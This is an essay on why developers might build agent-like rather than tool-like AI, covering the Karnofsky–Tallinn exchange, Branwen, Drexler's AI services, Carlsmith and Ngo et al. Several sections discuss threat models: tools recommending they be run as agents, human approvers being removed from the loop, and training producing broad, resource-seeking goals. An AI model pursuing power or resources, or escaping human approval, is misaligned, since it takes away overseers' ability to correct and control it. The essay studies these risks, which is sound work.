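# Tool-like and agent-like AI: why developers build agents, and whether warnings about their power change that

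## What "tool" and "agent" mean, and the two questions in dispute

A tool AI computes an answer or a plan and shows it to a person, who decides whether to act on it. An agent AI chooses and carries out actions itself in pursuit of a goal. The distinction entered debates about advanced AI in 2011 and 2012, when a small circle of researchers and donors was arguing over what form artificial general intelligence (AGI) would take. AGI means a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Many who worried about AGI assumed that it would be an agent. Others replied that a tool could deliver most of the same benefits at much lower risk.

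That reply changed the question from one about engineering to one about motives, namely why developers would build agents if tools are safer. Another question is how developers respond to the warnings. People who warn about agents usually say that such systems would be dangerous because they would be extremely capable, and a developer may take that as a reason for caution or as a reason to build them.

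### Karnofsky's distinction

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, worked out the distinction in a phone call with Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers who built Skype (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*). They were debating the value of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied how to make AGI "Friendly", meaning safe because of its goals. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn then emailed each other until late June.

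On the phone Karnofsky argued that a computer able to calculate how the world would respond to different actions could simply report its results. Tallinn answered that the calculation might itself do harm, for instance if a powerful system took over vast resources to produce or check its answer. Karnofsky then wrote out the program he had in mind. In mathematical notation its core is:

\[
a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} U\big(f(a, D)\big)
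\]

Here *D* is a fixed body of data and *A* a list of possible actions. The function *f* predicts the outcome of each action, and *U* scores that outcome by what the user asked for. The program finds the action with the highest score. Its last line reports that action and its predicted consequences to the user, but the program does not carry the action out.

Karnofsky's everyday example of a tool was Google Maps. The user enters a destination, and the software scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky wrote on 15 May 2011 that Google Maps does not drive the car, and that connecting the two would be "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

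A self-driving car makes that connection. Like Google Maps, it computes a route, but it also steers, brakes and accelerates. The passenger picks the destination and has no say over the steps in between. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that driverless taxis could not serve the public efficiently if riders had to specify every action, and that such a car must sometimes avoid an accident with no time to consult a human controller. Engineers speak of a "human in the loop" when a person must approve or carry out a step before a system's output takes effect. A driver using Google Maps fills that role at every turn, while a driverless taxi mostly operates without anyone in it.

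Karnofsky published a more precise version in his 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, part of which survives in a forum post, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. He wrote that a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent executes the action. Wherever programmers can separate these two steps in the code, they can build either a tool or an agent. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could equally well have displayed its top candidate answers with their scores.

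He also distinguished the tool from the "oracle", a question-answering AI that the Singularity Institute had discussed. He understood the oracle in those discussions to be a confined agent with its own goals. His tool had no goals and so no motive to deceive anyone, although it might misread a question and rank the wrong option first.

Karnofsky concluded from this that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". Practically all software to that date could run as a tool and usually did, including programs that gave better answers than people in their own domains. He also thought, though not with high confidence, that intelligence inherently involves listing and scoring possible actions before executing any, so people would be able to choose whether an AGI took that last step too.

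In June 2011, Tallinn had already restated the prediction as three claims that all had to hold: the first AGI would be of the Google Maps kind, its calculations would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create an AGI of another kind. He read Karnofsky as giving this combination a probability of 99% or more, a paraphrase that Karnofsky called inexact but perhaps close enough. Tallinn's own figure was below 10%, and probably below 1% once he weighed further evidence. Neither man had data to support these numbers. Karnofsky attributed the disagreement more to philosophy and "social science-type intuitions" about how people would use such a system than to computer science.

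In his exchange with Karnofsky, Tallinn pointed out that a tool could be turned into an agent by a very simple outer program that asks it for the best action, carries that action out and asks again. Asked whether that extension would be trivial, Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely". If a few lines of code separate the two designs, the future of tool AI depends mainly on whether anyone wants to write them. Critics soon took up both parts of Karnofsky's case. Stuart Armstrong questioned the safety of tools in *Tools versus agents*, and the essayist Gwern Branwen addressed their appeal in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

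Karnofsky allowed for designs between tool and agent. A tool that needed more data could propose how to collect it, and its operators could let it skip particular steps of human review once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended. A system could thus become more agent-like gradually.

### Agency as breadth of goals

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, instead drew the line according to how much of the world and the future a system's goals cover. He pictured general AI as a large collection of "AI services", each performing a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. He contrasted these with the AGI agent of earlier writing, a single system with open-ended goals that extend into the indefinite future.

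A service in this sense may act on its own, and Drexler counted steering cars among the services that AI already provided. The driverless taxi is an agent by Karnofsky's test, but it belongs with the services because its goal is only to reach one destination and ends on arrival.

The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey treats the distinction between tools and agents as a matter of degree. Bayesian Investor's *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022) describes software as more "agenty" when its goals cover a wide range of domains and long time horizons. How much the software knows does not affect how agenty it is. Drexler's standard example is machine translation, which would benefit from a deep understanding of psychology, history or geophysics. A translation system's task ends with the translated text, however much it learns about those subjects.

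In an earlier review, *Drexler on AI Risk*, McCluskey gave two clear cases at opposite ends of the range: software that waits for a command, produces a result and returns to its prior state, and a general-purpose system meant to maximise a company's stock price. Between them, some narrow software has to remember things, and he conceded that memory makes it complicated to say whether the software's goal is still narrow. He was unsure where to place Siri and Alexa, because their designers have some incentive to give them long-term goals so that they adapt to each customer. He was dissatisfied with the available descriptions of the boundary but expected machine-learning developers to agree on the cases that matter.

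McCluskey's 2022 essay uses a pizza company to show how an organisation's goals can gradually become open-ended without anyone intending it. He imagines founding the company and, with a few hundred employees, still being able to dictate the recipe and every policy. Once there are thousands, he has to delegate, and staff must use their own judgment to balance taste against health, so the company becomes weakly agent-like. If he then gives up managing and invests in many companies, he will tend to reward whichever ones maximise discounted future profits, without looking closely at how they do it.

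The word "agent" also has a technical use that can mislead here. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Researchers call the result an agent whatever its task. Drexler stresses that rewards shape behaviour only during training, and that a trained system does its job without receiving any. Reinforcement learning can produce a system with a very narrow task, so the training method alone is not enough to determine how broad a system's goals are.

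### The product sense, and one coding assistant

Since large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and so produce more of it) arrived, "AI agent" has become a name for a kind of product that runs a language model in a loop with software tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, until the task is finished. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents thirty of these systems and acknowledges that definitions are "nebulous" and differ between fields. The index's website lists autonomy, meaning operation with minimal human oversight, and the pursuit of complex goals among the marks of an agent. The paper uses "autonomy" to mean only automation without a human in the loop, and does not claim that the system has a will of its own.

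Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant of this type to fix the fault behind a failing test in an accounting program. The assistant reads the relevant files, edits them, runs the test, reads the error message and tries again. After forty minutes the test passes, and the assistant submits its changes for the programmer to approve.

In the product sense, this assistant is an agent. By Karnofsky's definition, it is an agent within its working copy of the code, where it executes its own edits and test runs, but a tool in the decision that affects the company's customers, because it reports and a person decides whether to adopt the repair. If the programmer switches off the approval step, it becomes an agent throughout. By Drexler and McCluskey's measure, it is hardly an agent with or without that step, because its goal covers one fault in one program and ends when the test passes. Chai and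 Railton similarly describe present systems as free only to form sub-goals and carry out plans, while people mostly set the end goals, as when an engineer assigns a task to a coding agent.

If the company kept the same model and loop but told the assistant to improve the firm's software in whatever way raises profits over the next five years, and gave it persistent memory and a budget, the assistant would rank high on goal breadth. McCluskey thought it mostly correct that intelligence is the hard part and that agency, in Drexler's sense, is closer to writing a prompt. If so, broad goals, like Tallinn's outer loop, are easy to add once the capable system exists, however hard it may be to get them right.

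Some social scientists argue that agency is something people attribute to a system, not something the system has. Timaite and Castelle make this case in *Agents without Agency* (2025), drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology. They argue that people attribute agency in particular social settings, and that doing so affects who is held responsible for what. They cite a study in which some people came to regard a chatbot as an agent and others did not. On their account, talk of "increasingly agentic" models makes no sense, and it helps companies shift blame for harm onto the model.

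The objection counts against any attempt to measure a machine's agency as a single quantity. It counts less against the definitions above, because an observer can check whether a person must approve a step, or how long an instruction remains in force, without deciding whether the machine is "really" an agent. It is also a good reason to be cautious about product labels, since a firm may call its software an agent for reasons that have little to do with how the software works.

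### The two questions

How strong is the pull toward agents? Karnofsky thought in 2011 that sensible people would feel little temptation to connect the map to the car. McCluskey was still asking in 2022 about a different temptation, whether AI researchers would see incentives to give their systems broad goals. Customers may gladly pay for a car that drives itself or an assistant that edits code and still have no use for a system with open-ended goals. Evidence of a pull toward systems that act is therefore not evidence of a pull toward systems with broad goals, unless the first tends to lead to the second.

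The other question is whether power warnings weaken or strengthen developers' incentive to build agents. A power warning is a public claim that goal-directed AI would be dangerous because it would be extremely capable. Tallinn valued the Singularity Institute most for pointing out the danger, since the AI developers he had talked to were often unaware of it. Karnofsky expected awareness to help less. He argued in the 2012 critique that a programmer who launched an agent to gain power would be knowingly ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security measures to stop the launch.

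McCluskey thought the warning itself could do harm. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a more capable one. Drexler held that this could happen across a whole research process, with no single system rewriting itself. In his earlier review, McCluskey advised safety researchers not to imply that anyone knew whether self-rewriting systems would win, because telling AI researchers that such systems were "much more powerful" might tempt them to try building one. He also did not want safety researchers to play down the power of these systems too much, since people might then grow complacent about the risks.

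Readers had run into the same difficulty in the forum comments on Karnofsky's critique. One compared agent AI to the atomic bomb and wrote that once people know such a thing is possible, they never rest until they have achieved it. Another doubted this because, as far as anyone could tell, nobody had built a cobalt bomb or a bomb able to crack the planet. The first replied that a planet-cracking bomb could benefit no one, whereas AI could bring something "priceless".

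## The argument that developers will choose agents

Karnofsky's prediction in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* rested partly on how existing software works. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied in 2012 that Karnofsky was counting only the software people notice. Computers reallocate memory without anyone's approval, cars adjust their fuel mix and apply stability control without the driver's input, factory robots move their own arms, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice programs that make suggestions because they have to look at the suggestions, but most lines of code don't make any.

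Yudkowsky's explanation was economic. Whether a program should ask a person first depends on what the advice costs and how much it improves the result, and he thought that leaving the person out was more often than not the better choice. He regarded programs that rely on human advice as exceptions that remain in use mainly where people can still do something machines cannot. In some theorem-proving software, for example, a mathematician suggests a route to the proof and the program follows it.

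These examples are good evidence that people readily let a machine act without their approval when its mistakes do little harm or it is far faster than they are. They are weaker evidence that people would do the same with a system that plans a medical trial or reorganises a company. A memory allocator is an agent by Karnofsky's test, but its goal hardly extends beyond the next second, and nobody loses much when it makes a bad choice.

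Yudkowsky also doubted that the person at the approval step would understand what they were approving. Karnofsky's program was supposed to score every possible action, which no program can do for hard problems. Even Google Maps does not examine every route, and researchers took about thirty years to develop a program that solves any position of the Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A planning system that improved on such results would have to do original research, including writing and running its own programs. People might then be unable to check its reasons. The only justification for a move by the chess computer Deep Blue was a search tree of billions of positions. If a planning system recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no biologist could confirm by inspection that the protein would fold as predicted.

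A person who cannot check a program's recommendation causes delay and adds less safety than Karnofsky hoped. They may still add some safety by testing a recommended protein in a laboratory before giving it to a patient, or by rejecting a plan for reasons the program's analysis left out.

### A planning tool that recommends an agent

Stuart Armstrong thought that a good enough planning tool would recommend running itself as an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, a user asks a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the resources at hand, such as money, energy and social influence. The AI is one of those resources, and it may be cleverer and faster than anything else the user owns. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to run the AI as an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI gets smarter.

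A tool could recommend running itself as an agent without wanting anything. In Karnofsky's formula, this option will score highest if the list of actions includes plans that use the software itself, the prediction function can predict how well the software would perform, and the score has no penalty for the user's loss of control. Google Maps fails the first condition because its list contains only routes. A general planner asked by a manager how to raise profits could meet all three conditions unless its designers had taken care to prevent it.

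Armstrong noted that the recommendation could be less direct. A complicated plan might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or might lead people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes something close to the second possibility in navigation software. So many drivers follow the software's routes that it changes traffic patterns and can make congestion worse. Each driver can ignore the route, but the combined effect resembles that of a system steering the cars.

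One reader objected that a tool does nothing by default. If told to do a finite task and stop, the reader argued, it will not create an agent to carry on, because that would violate the instruction to stop. Armstrong answered that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop ends its calculation but does not restrict what the plan contains. The reader was not persuaded, and replied that Google Maps does not give directions to Timbuktu when asked the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong conceded that he had described a toy case, and that the main question was how far it extended to real systems, which would take a much longer project to answer.

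To explain why developers would build agents, the argument must also assume that an agent would do better than a person who follows the tool's instructions. If people improved the results enough at the approval step, an accurate planner would advise keeping them there rather than running the AI as an agent.

### The slowest step

Branwen supplied the missing premise with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a whole process gains when one part of it speeds up. If a step takes up a fraction *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, the process as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

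\[
\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}
\]

However large *s* becomes, the total can never fall below the time that the other steps take.

Suppose a job needs 60 minutes of machine work and 6 minutes for a person to approve the result. If engineers make the machine ten times faster, the job takes 12 minutes instead of 66, and the person's approval takes up half of that time. Removing the person would then halve the total to 6 minutes.

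| Machine work | Total with approval | Total without approval | Speed gained by removing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 66 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | 2 times |
| 0.6 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 11 times |

Each improvement in the machine makes the human approver a larger share of the delay, because the approver's pace stays the same. The temptation to do without approvers therefore grows as AI gets better. Branwen's example was high-frequency trading, in which firms compete to place orders within tiny fractions of a second. If human oversight causes half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can make those decisions at most twice as fast.

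The table also shows a limit to the argument, because removing the person saves six minutes in every row. For someone who needs one answer this week, that saving is the same whether the machine is fast or slow. The ratio matters to a firm with a long queue of jobs, or with a rival who might finish first. Even with a queue, the approver can check one job while the machine works on the next. If each takes six minutes per job, they finish ten jobs an hour, as many as the machine would finish alone. Once the machine is faster than that, the firm must hire more approvers, check only a sample or drop the check to keep up.

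Approval slows work most when each step depends on the one before, because nobody can work ahead. If the coding assistant makes fifty edits and test runs during its forty-minute repair of an accounting program, and the programmer spends a minute approving each one, the repair takes 90 minutes. If the programmer approves only the finished repair and spends six minutes on it, the total is 46 minutes. Without that last check, it is 40. Most of the time saved comes from letting the assistant act freely within its working copy, and comparatively little from letting it change the software that customers use. Amdahl's law therefore gives a strong reason to remove approval from intermediate steps and a weaker one to remove it from the final step. A firm may still end up removing both. One of Armstrong's readers asked how anyone would stop people from making a tool more agent-like when each small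 change seems like a good idea at the time.

Branwen also made the economic argument that people at the approval step can make results worse. His best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level let the program do most of the playing and improved its results by choosing among its suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. After that, people mostly just prepared openings in advance.

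Branwen expected a similar decline elsewhere, as people who mostly approve a machine's choices lose the skill to question them. But chess supports this conclusion better than most fields would, because every game produces a clear result, players can repeat the experiment thousands of times, and a loss harms nobody. When serious errors are rare and expensive, a firm may need years to learn whether its approvers prevent more harm than they cause. Branwen himself mentioned the losses at the trading firm Knight Capital, where an automated system went wrong, and argued that firms which keep few people in the loop will struggle to find a fault before the losses mount. He granted that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but he thought that "the pressure will always be there".

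### Choosing what to learn from

Branwen argues that even a developer who doesn't care about speed might want an agent, because agents would also be better at answering questions. A system learns more efficiently if it can choose what data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run. A tool that learns from a fixed dataset is limited to the data in it.

One version of this is active learning, in which the program chooses which examples to have labeled. Suppose a program must find the weight at which parcels start to jam a sorting machine, somewhere between 0 and 1,024 grams, by testing one parcel at a time. If it starts at 512 grams and the parcel jams, the limit is below 512, so it tries 256 next. Each test halves the range, so ten tests locate the limit to within a gram. Ten parcels of random weight would leave a range of about 170 grams on average, and narrowing it to one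 gram would take about 2,000 parcels. Branwen cited a 2010 survey by Burr Settles for the general result. In simple problems like this, the number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε grows in proportion to 1/ε when they arrive at random, but only in proportion to log(1/ε) when the program chooses them.

The advantage shrinks if the machine sometimes jams for no reason, or if jamming depends on twenty features of a parcel and not just its weight, but the principle still applies. Branwen's example was an image classifier that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat. It will learn to answer "dog" every time, and another hundred photographs of dogs will not help. A program that could request photographs of cats would improve much faster.

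He found such choices at every level of AI systems. Neural networks (programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers) can learn to focus on the most relevant parts of an input, an ability known as attention. Others decide how long to work on a problem, or help to design other networks. Some learn by acting in an environment. The Go program AlphaGo first reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in records of human games. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that the records did not contain. A robot arm also benefits from learning through action, because a random series of movements will almost never grip an object. The arm has to try something, improve on its best attempt and try again.

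Branwen used "action" very broadly here, and much of his evidence concerns choices that would not make a system an agent by Karnofsky's test. A program that decides which part of an X-ray to examine closely and then shows its conclusion to a doctor is still a tool. So is the parcel program, provided that a member of staff runs the tests it requests. A system that learned by acting can also work as a tool afterwards. For example, a Go program that trained by playing itself can be used only to suggest moves to a human player. The argument therefore gives developers a strong reason to let systems choose and experiment during training, but less reason to let the finished product act without approval.

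The exception is learning that has to happen in the real world. The ten parcel tests must happen in order, since each depends on the result of the last, and an approver who spent six minutes on each would add an hour. For a program that needed thousands of experiments in sequence, approval would again be the slowest step.

Branwen acknowledged that agents can be harder to build and can need far more computing power to train. Parts of such a system may learn from less data, but the added flexibility requires additional data. He called reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. He claimed that agents eventually do better than tools, and that their advantage grows as tasks become harder.

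### The superset proof

Branwen offered what he called a trivial proof that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can restrict itself to communicating answers. Where further action is useless, it refrains and performs as well as the tool. Where action helps, it performs better. In symbols, if *T* is the set of things a tool can do, *G* the larger set open to an agent, and *V* the value of the result, then

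\[
\max_{a \in G} V(a) \;\geq\; \max_{a \in T} V(a) \qquad \text{because } T \subseteq G
\]

The inequality is true, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and a developer has to use whatever system training produces. Branwen himself said that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and enough time for the benefits of exploration to outweigh the losses. He also allowed that someone might accept the proof and still believe that agents and tools are equally intelligent.

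Both conditions can be difficult to meet. An agent that learns by trial and error discovers that an action is harmful by taking it, or by trying a similar one in a simulation that may not match the real world. A tool that makes the same mistake only suggests the harmful action, and a person may reject the suggestion. Similarly, an employee with unlimited access to a company's bank account can do everything that one with a spending limit can, and could always choose to spend modestly. Companies set limits anyway, because an employee who could use the money well may not do so.

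Whether a firm should accept the risk depends on the size of the gain and of the loss. If dropping human approval saves $20 per software repair, but one repair in 10,000 causes a $500,000 accident that the approver would have prevented, the expected loss is $50 per repair and the tool is the better choice. But if nine-tenths of the damage falls on customers who cannot recover it, the firm's own expected loss is only $5, so it profits by removing the approver and chooses the agent, although the tool would be better for everyone taken together. Laws that make firms pay for accidents could reverse the choice without any change to the technology.

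### Usefulness, technique and accident

The fullest assessment of these incentives from this period is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report he first released in April 2021 while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considered systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as science, hacking or business strategy. They use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. That model is accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people.

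Carlsmith gave the most weight to usefulness. Creating a product, running an experiment and winning an election all require choosing actions by their likely consequences, often with little room for trial and error. An AI that could not do this would be of limited use for such tasks. Planning would help even a system that only provided information, since it would have to decide what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow. Carlsmith also expected that people could at first do some parts of a larger automated process, including oversight, but would slow it down more as the machines grew faster. He cited Branwen's essay, so he and Branwen are not independent authorities on this point.

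His other reasons apply even if nobody wants an agent. With the available techniques, building an agent may be the easiest way to get something else. If developers lack the data to automate thousands of tasks one by one, they may do better to train a general planner with broad knowledge and then adapt it to each task. Planning may also emerge as a by-product of sophistication. A system trained to predict text could develop internal planning because planning improves its predictions, and its designers might not be able to tell.

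Carlsmith called all of these "incentives", and illustrated this usage with an example. If people will pay for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay as much or more for fire-resistant ones. In the same sense, there could be strong incentives to build agents even if every customer would be content with a tool.

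He gave a 65% probability that building such systems would be possible and financially feasible by 2070. If it was, he gave an 80% probability that there would be strong incentives to build them by then, which makes the probability of both 52%. He warned that his premises were too imprecise for proper forecasting and that readers should hold the numbers lightly.

Carlsmith's 80% applies to systems that plan in order to promote their objectives and have a grasp of power and strategy that the self-driving cars and game-playing programs of the time lacked. His definition can include a system that only answers questions, so the 80% is not the probability that developers will remove people from the loop. The definition also doesn't require the open-ended, long-term goals that worried Drexler and McCluskey.

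The remaining 20% came mainly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness would not be very useful. Carlsmith thought people had a poor record of predicting which abilities a task requires from how humans do it. The self-driving cars he knew of, for example, managed with little of the broad understanding that driving might seem to require. Specialised systems might instead handle most work, as Drexler maintained. He denied that open-ended agents would add much value. Carlsmith replied that a collection of specialised systems can form an agent. To automate a chief executive's strategic planning, a company could use one program to generate plans, another to predict earnings, a third to predict whether a panel of people would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth to divide the work. The combination would be designed to maximise long-term earnings, even though none of the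 four programs has that goal on its own.

He also listed considerations that favour tools. One is the danger that agents will behave in unintended ways, which gives developers a reason to prefer tools. He expected liability, regulation and public backlash to strengthen that reason, but he doubted that every developer would give the danger equal weight.

### How training could produce broad goals

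None of this explains why a system that acts would acquire goals of wide scope. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes how training might produce such goals. It assumes that developers first train a large network to predict data, then adjust it by reinforcement learning on many computer-based tasks, with rewards based on human judgments.

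They define a system as planning towards a goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their clearest example was PlaNet, a program that learns one model of how its environment changes and another of what earns reward. At each step it generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, adds up the expected reward and revises its plans towards the better ones. PlaNet does the calculation Karnofsky described, with learned models in place of his functions *f* and *U*, but then acts on the result.

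PlaNet's designers built it to plan, but Ngo and colleagues gathered signs that a network without a built-in planner could develop the ability through training alone. In a simple car-racing game, one network that received only rewards learned to predict the results of its actions as a by-product. Others formed internal representations that helped them plan routes through unfamiliar places. Language models could write plans of many steps, and with a program called AutoGPT, users could turn a conversational model into a system that pursued goals. The three researchers took no firm position on how far existing networks had goals of their own. They argued that because planning makes efficient use of limited data, developers would build networks capable of it and training would strengthen it.

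They suggested several ways systems could move from there to broad goals, meaning goals that apply over long periods, at large scales, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations. Developers might train systems directly on long and open-ended work such as scientific research or running an organisation. A system might also apply a learned goal to new tasks. OpenAI trained the model InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it then followed them in French as well. A system might similarly learn to follow instructions that take far longer to carry out than any in its training. Finally, training may favour simple goals, and "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions until Friday".

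The case for agents depends on this link, because it would explain how developers who wanted only competent systems could end up with ones whose goals reached much further. The evidence for it was indirect. Racing games and navigation tasks are far simpler than running a company, and the goal that carried over from English to French did not become longer-term. A system that had learned a broad goal of following instructions would also leave people in charge of what it did next, but Ngo and colleagues worried that a system might learn a different goal. Many tasks require resources, for example, so training could repeatedly reward a system for acquiring them until it pursued resources for their own sake.

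### What draws firms, and what draws researchers

Most of these arguments concern firms. An agent saves wages and time, and customers often want a finished job rather than advice. Competition also puts pressure on firms that would prefer to build tools. If one company delivers in six minutes what a more careful competitor delivers in twelve, the competitor may have to drop its approval step or lose customers, even though both companies might have been content to keep the step. Carlsmith expected incautious developers to put this kind of pressure on cautious ones. The incentive to build agents has a limit, however, because a company that sells code-repair software benefits from a system that finishes repairs unaided, but not obviously from one that also has plans for the next decade.

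Researchers may have their own reasons to build agents. Yudkowsky wrote in his reply that AI programmers were generally more interested in advancing the technology until cars could drive themselves than in improving route advice. Carlsmith mentioned in a footnote that someone might build dangerous agents out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. Prestige is plausibly another motive, since a Go program that beats every human player brings its makers more fame than one that predicts a professional's moves.

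Researchers may be drawn to agents partly because of how they define intelligence. A participant in the forum discussion *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* reported a definition then in circulation, that intelligence is the ability to work out how to steer reality in chosen directions with the resources available. Ngo and colleagues, citing a 2007 paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, wrote that highly intelligent agents should be very effective at achieving their goals. Someone who defines intelligence this way will tend to see a better agent as progress towards AGI and a better tool, such as a map, as a useful product.

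Curiosity would motivate researchers to build agents even where there was no profit in it. For a researcher who measures intelligence by the range of goals a system can achieve, any increase in that range is an advance. Liability laws and insurance premiums, which could change a firm's calculation, would also have less effect on this motive. But it has much weaker support than the commercial motive. The support consists of Yudkowsky's remark, Carlsmith's footnote and a way of defining intelligence, while the commercial argument describes a mechanism that anyone can check by timing the work.

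## The argument that bounded AI services would be enough

Drexler wrote in his 2019 report that scientific curiosity and long-standing aspirations would encourage work on AGI agents, but that the stronger drives of military competition, economic competition and human welfare "do not in themselves call for such agents". He thought the commercial motive was weak because customers pay for results, such as a safe car journey, a spacecraft design or a proof. If a collection of bounded services can deliver all of these, a company gains little by building a single system with open-ended goals.

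Drexler's position is compatible with much of the argument for removing human approval, because some of the services he describes would act without it. Sales of driverless taxis are therefore consistent with his position, but sales of a system that runs a company indefinitely would be evidence against it.

### How services add up to general ability

A fixed list of services could never be general, because new tasks keep appearing. Drexler therefore included a service that develops other services. If no existing system could handle a request, this service would ask the client what they want, suggest a design, build and test it, and improve it based on users' experience. Together, the services could then take on any task, although no single service would have every ability. Drexler regarded "comprehensive" in "Comprehensive AI Services" as equivalent to "general" in AGI.

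He applied the same reasoning to AI research. Advances in AI let people automate human tasks and do them faster. The parts of AI research not yet automated are human tasks, so advances in AI will speed up AI research too. When he wrote, programs were already searching for better neural-network designs and training methods, although people still had to define the range of designs to search.

Suppose one program proposes training methods, another tests them, and a third uses the best ones to build a translation system. A better training method can improve the next version of all three. Progress may become very fast, yet none of the programs rewrites itself. The translation system doesn't contain the machinery for developing AI, and engineers can test it thoroughly before anyone uses it. They could not do this with a system that keeps changing itself, because the version they tested would soon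 be replaced.

Drexler also argued that people could oversee this process without slowing it down. He distinguished participation, in which a person carries out a step of the research, from guidance (setting objectives and judging results) and monitoring (watching for signs of danger). Only participation slows the research. Better algorithms don't affect the outside world until someone builds an application with them, so basic research could run with little human involvement. Applications would need much more, but developers have to find out what people want anyway to build a useful product.

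This partly answers the argument from Amdahl's law, because it takes people out of the fastest part of the process and keeps them where their judgment is most useful. But if research moves faster than people can read, those monitoring it must either check a sample or rely on other AI systems to flag problems. Investigating a problem may still mean stopping the work. McCluskey, in *Drexler on AI Risk*, was unsure whether human oversight was compatible with rapid development.

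Drexler expected competition to keep services narrow. A program that spends computing time on anything except its task is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, so developers who improve efficiency will tend to remove the unrelated computation. In his summary of Drexler, Rohin Shah compares this to designing a racing car for speed and a bus for carrying passengers, rather than one generally capable vehicle. The argument is strongest for tasks that need little planning. If broad planning makes a system better at its task, competition could favour systems that plan broadly.

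### Whether people can keep the parts separate

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, and weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo thought many complex tasks could not easily be split. When he wrote his comments on Drexler's ideas, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and often revised it as he went. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and another would write the essay. A network might learn a good way to divide such work, but people might not understand the division. Ngo thought that requiring modules people could specify or even comprehend would be "very uncompetitive". He also argued that if nobody knows what each module does, calling it a service provides no safety, since each lobe of the human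 brain would also count as a service.

Shah drew a similar lesson from deep learning. Engineers used to build image-recognition and language software from separately designed components. They later got better results by training one network to turn raw input directly into final output, and robotics seemed to be moving in the same direction. Shah still expected services to come first, because structured methods tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single AGI agent to outperform the services at most tasks once developers could build one.

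The history of deep learning is better evidence about how to build a service than about whether developers need AGI agents. A single network that translates French into English has replaced several components, but its goal is still only to produce the translation. Ngo had another argument that doesn't depend on this history. People use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services also need the same abilities, it may be more efficient to combine them in one system, especially if that system can learn new tasks quickly without retraining. Even then, the system's broad abilities wouldn't necessarily give it broad goals.

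Broad goals seem hardest to avoid in the service that coordinates the others. Someone has to choose which services to use for a new task and combine their results, and Ngo thought that an AI doing this would need to understand the world broadly and follow complex plans for a long time. If that AI had its own goal, it could use all the other services to pursue it. He guessed that Drexler would divide the coordinator into bounded services too, which would again raise the question of whether a divided system could compete.

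In his 2022 essay, McCluskey disagreed with Ngo's objection as a general rule. He argued that companies can sometimes gain an advantage from software they understand, because they can more easily find its faults and build on it. Better tools could also help people understand more complicated systems. But he was not willing to bet that this would keep human-controlled services competitive.

### Who would need an AGI agent

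Drexler titled his chapter on incentives "AGI agents offer no compelling value". Many people believed that AGI agents were unavoidable, either because self-improving AI would become an agent or because agents would be too useful to resist. Drexler answered that a research process can improve AI without any self-improving agent, and that a service for developing services can supply whatever the agent would have. He also pointed out that clients could have separate systems compete to propose plans and look for faults in each other's.

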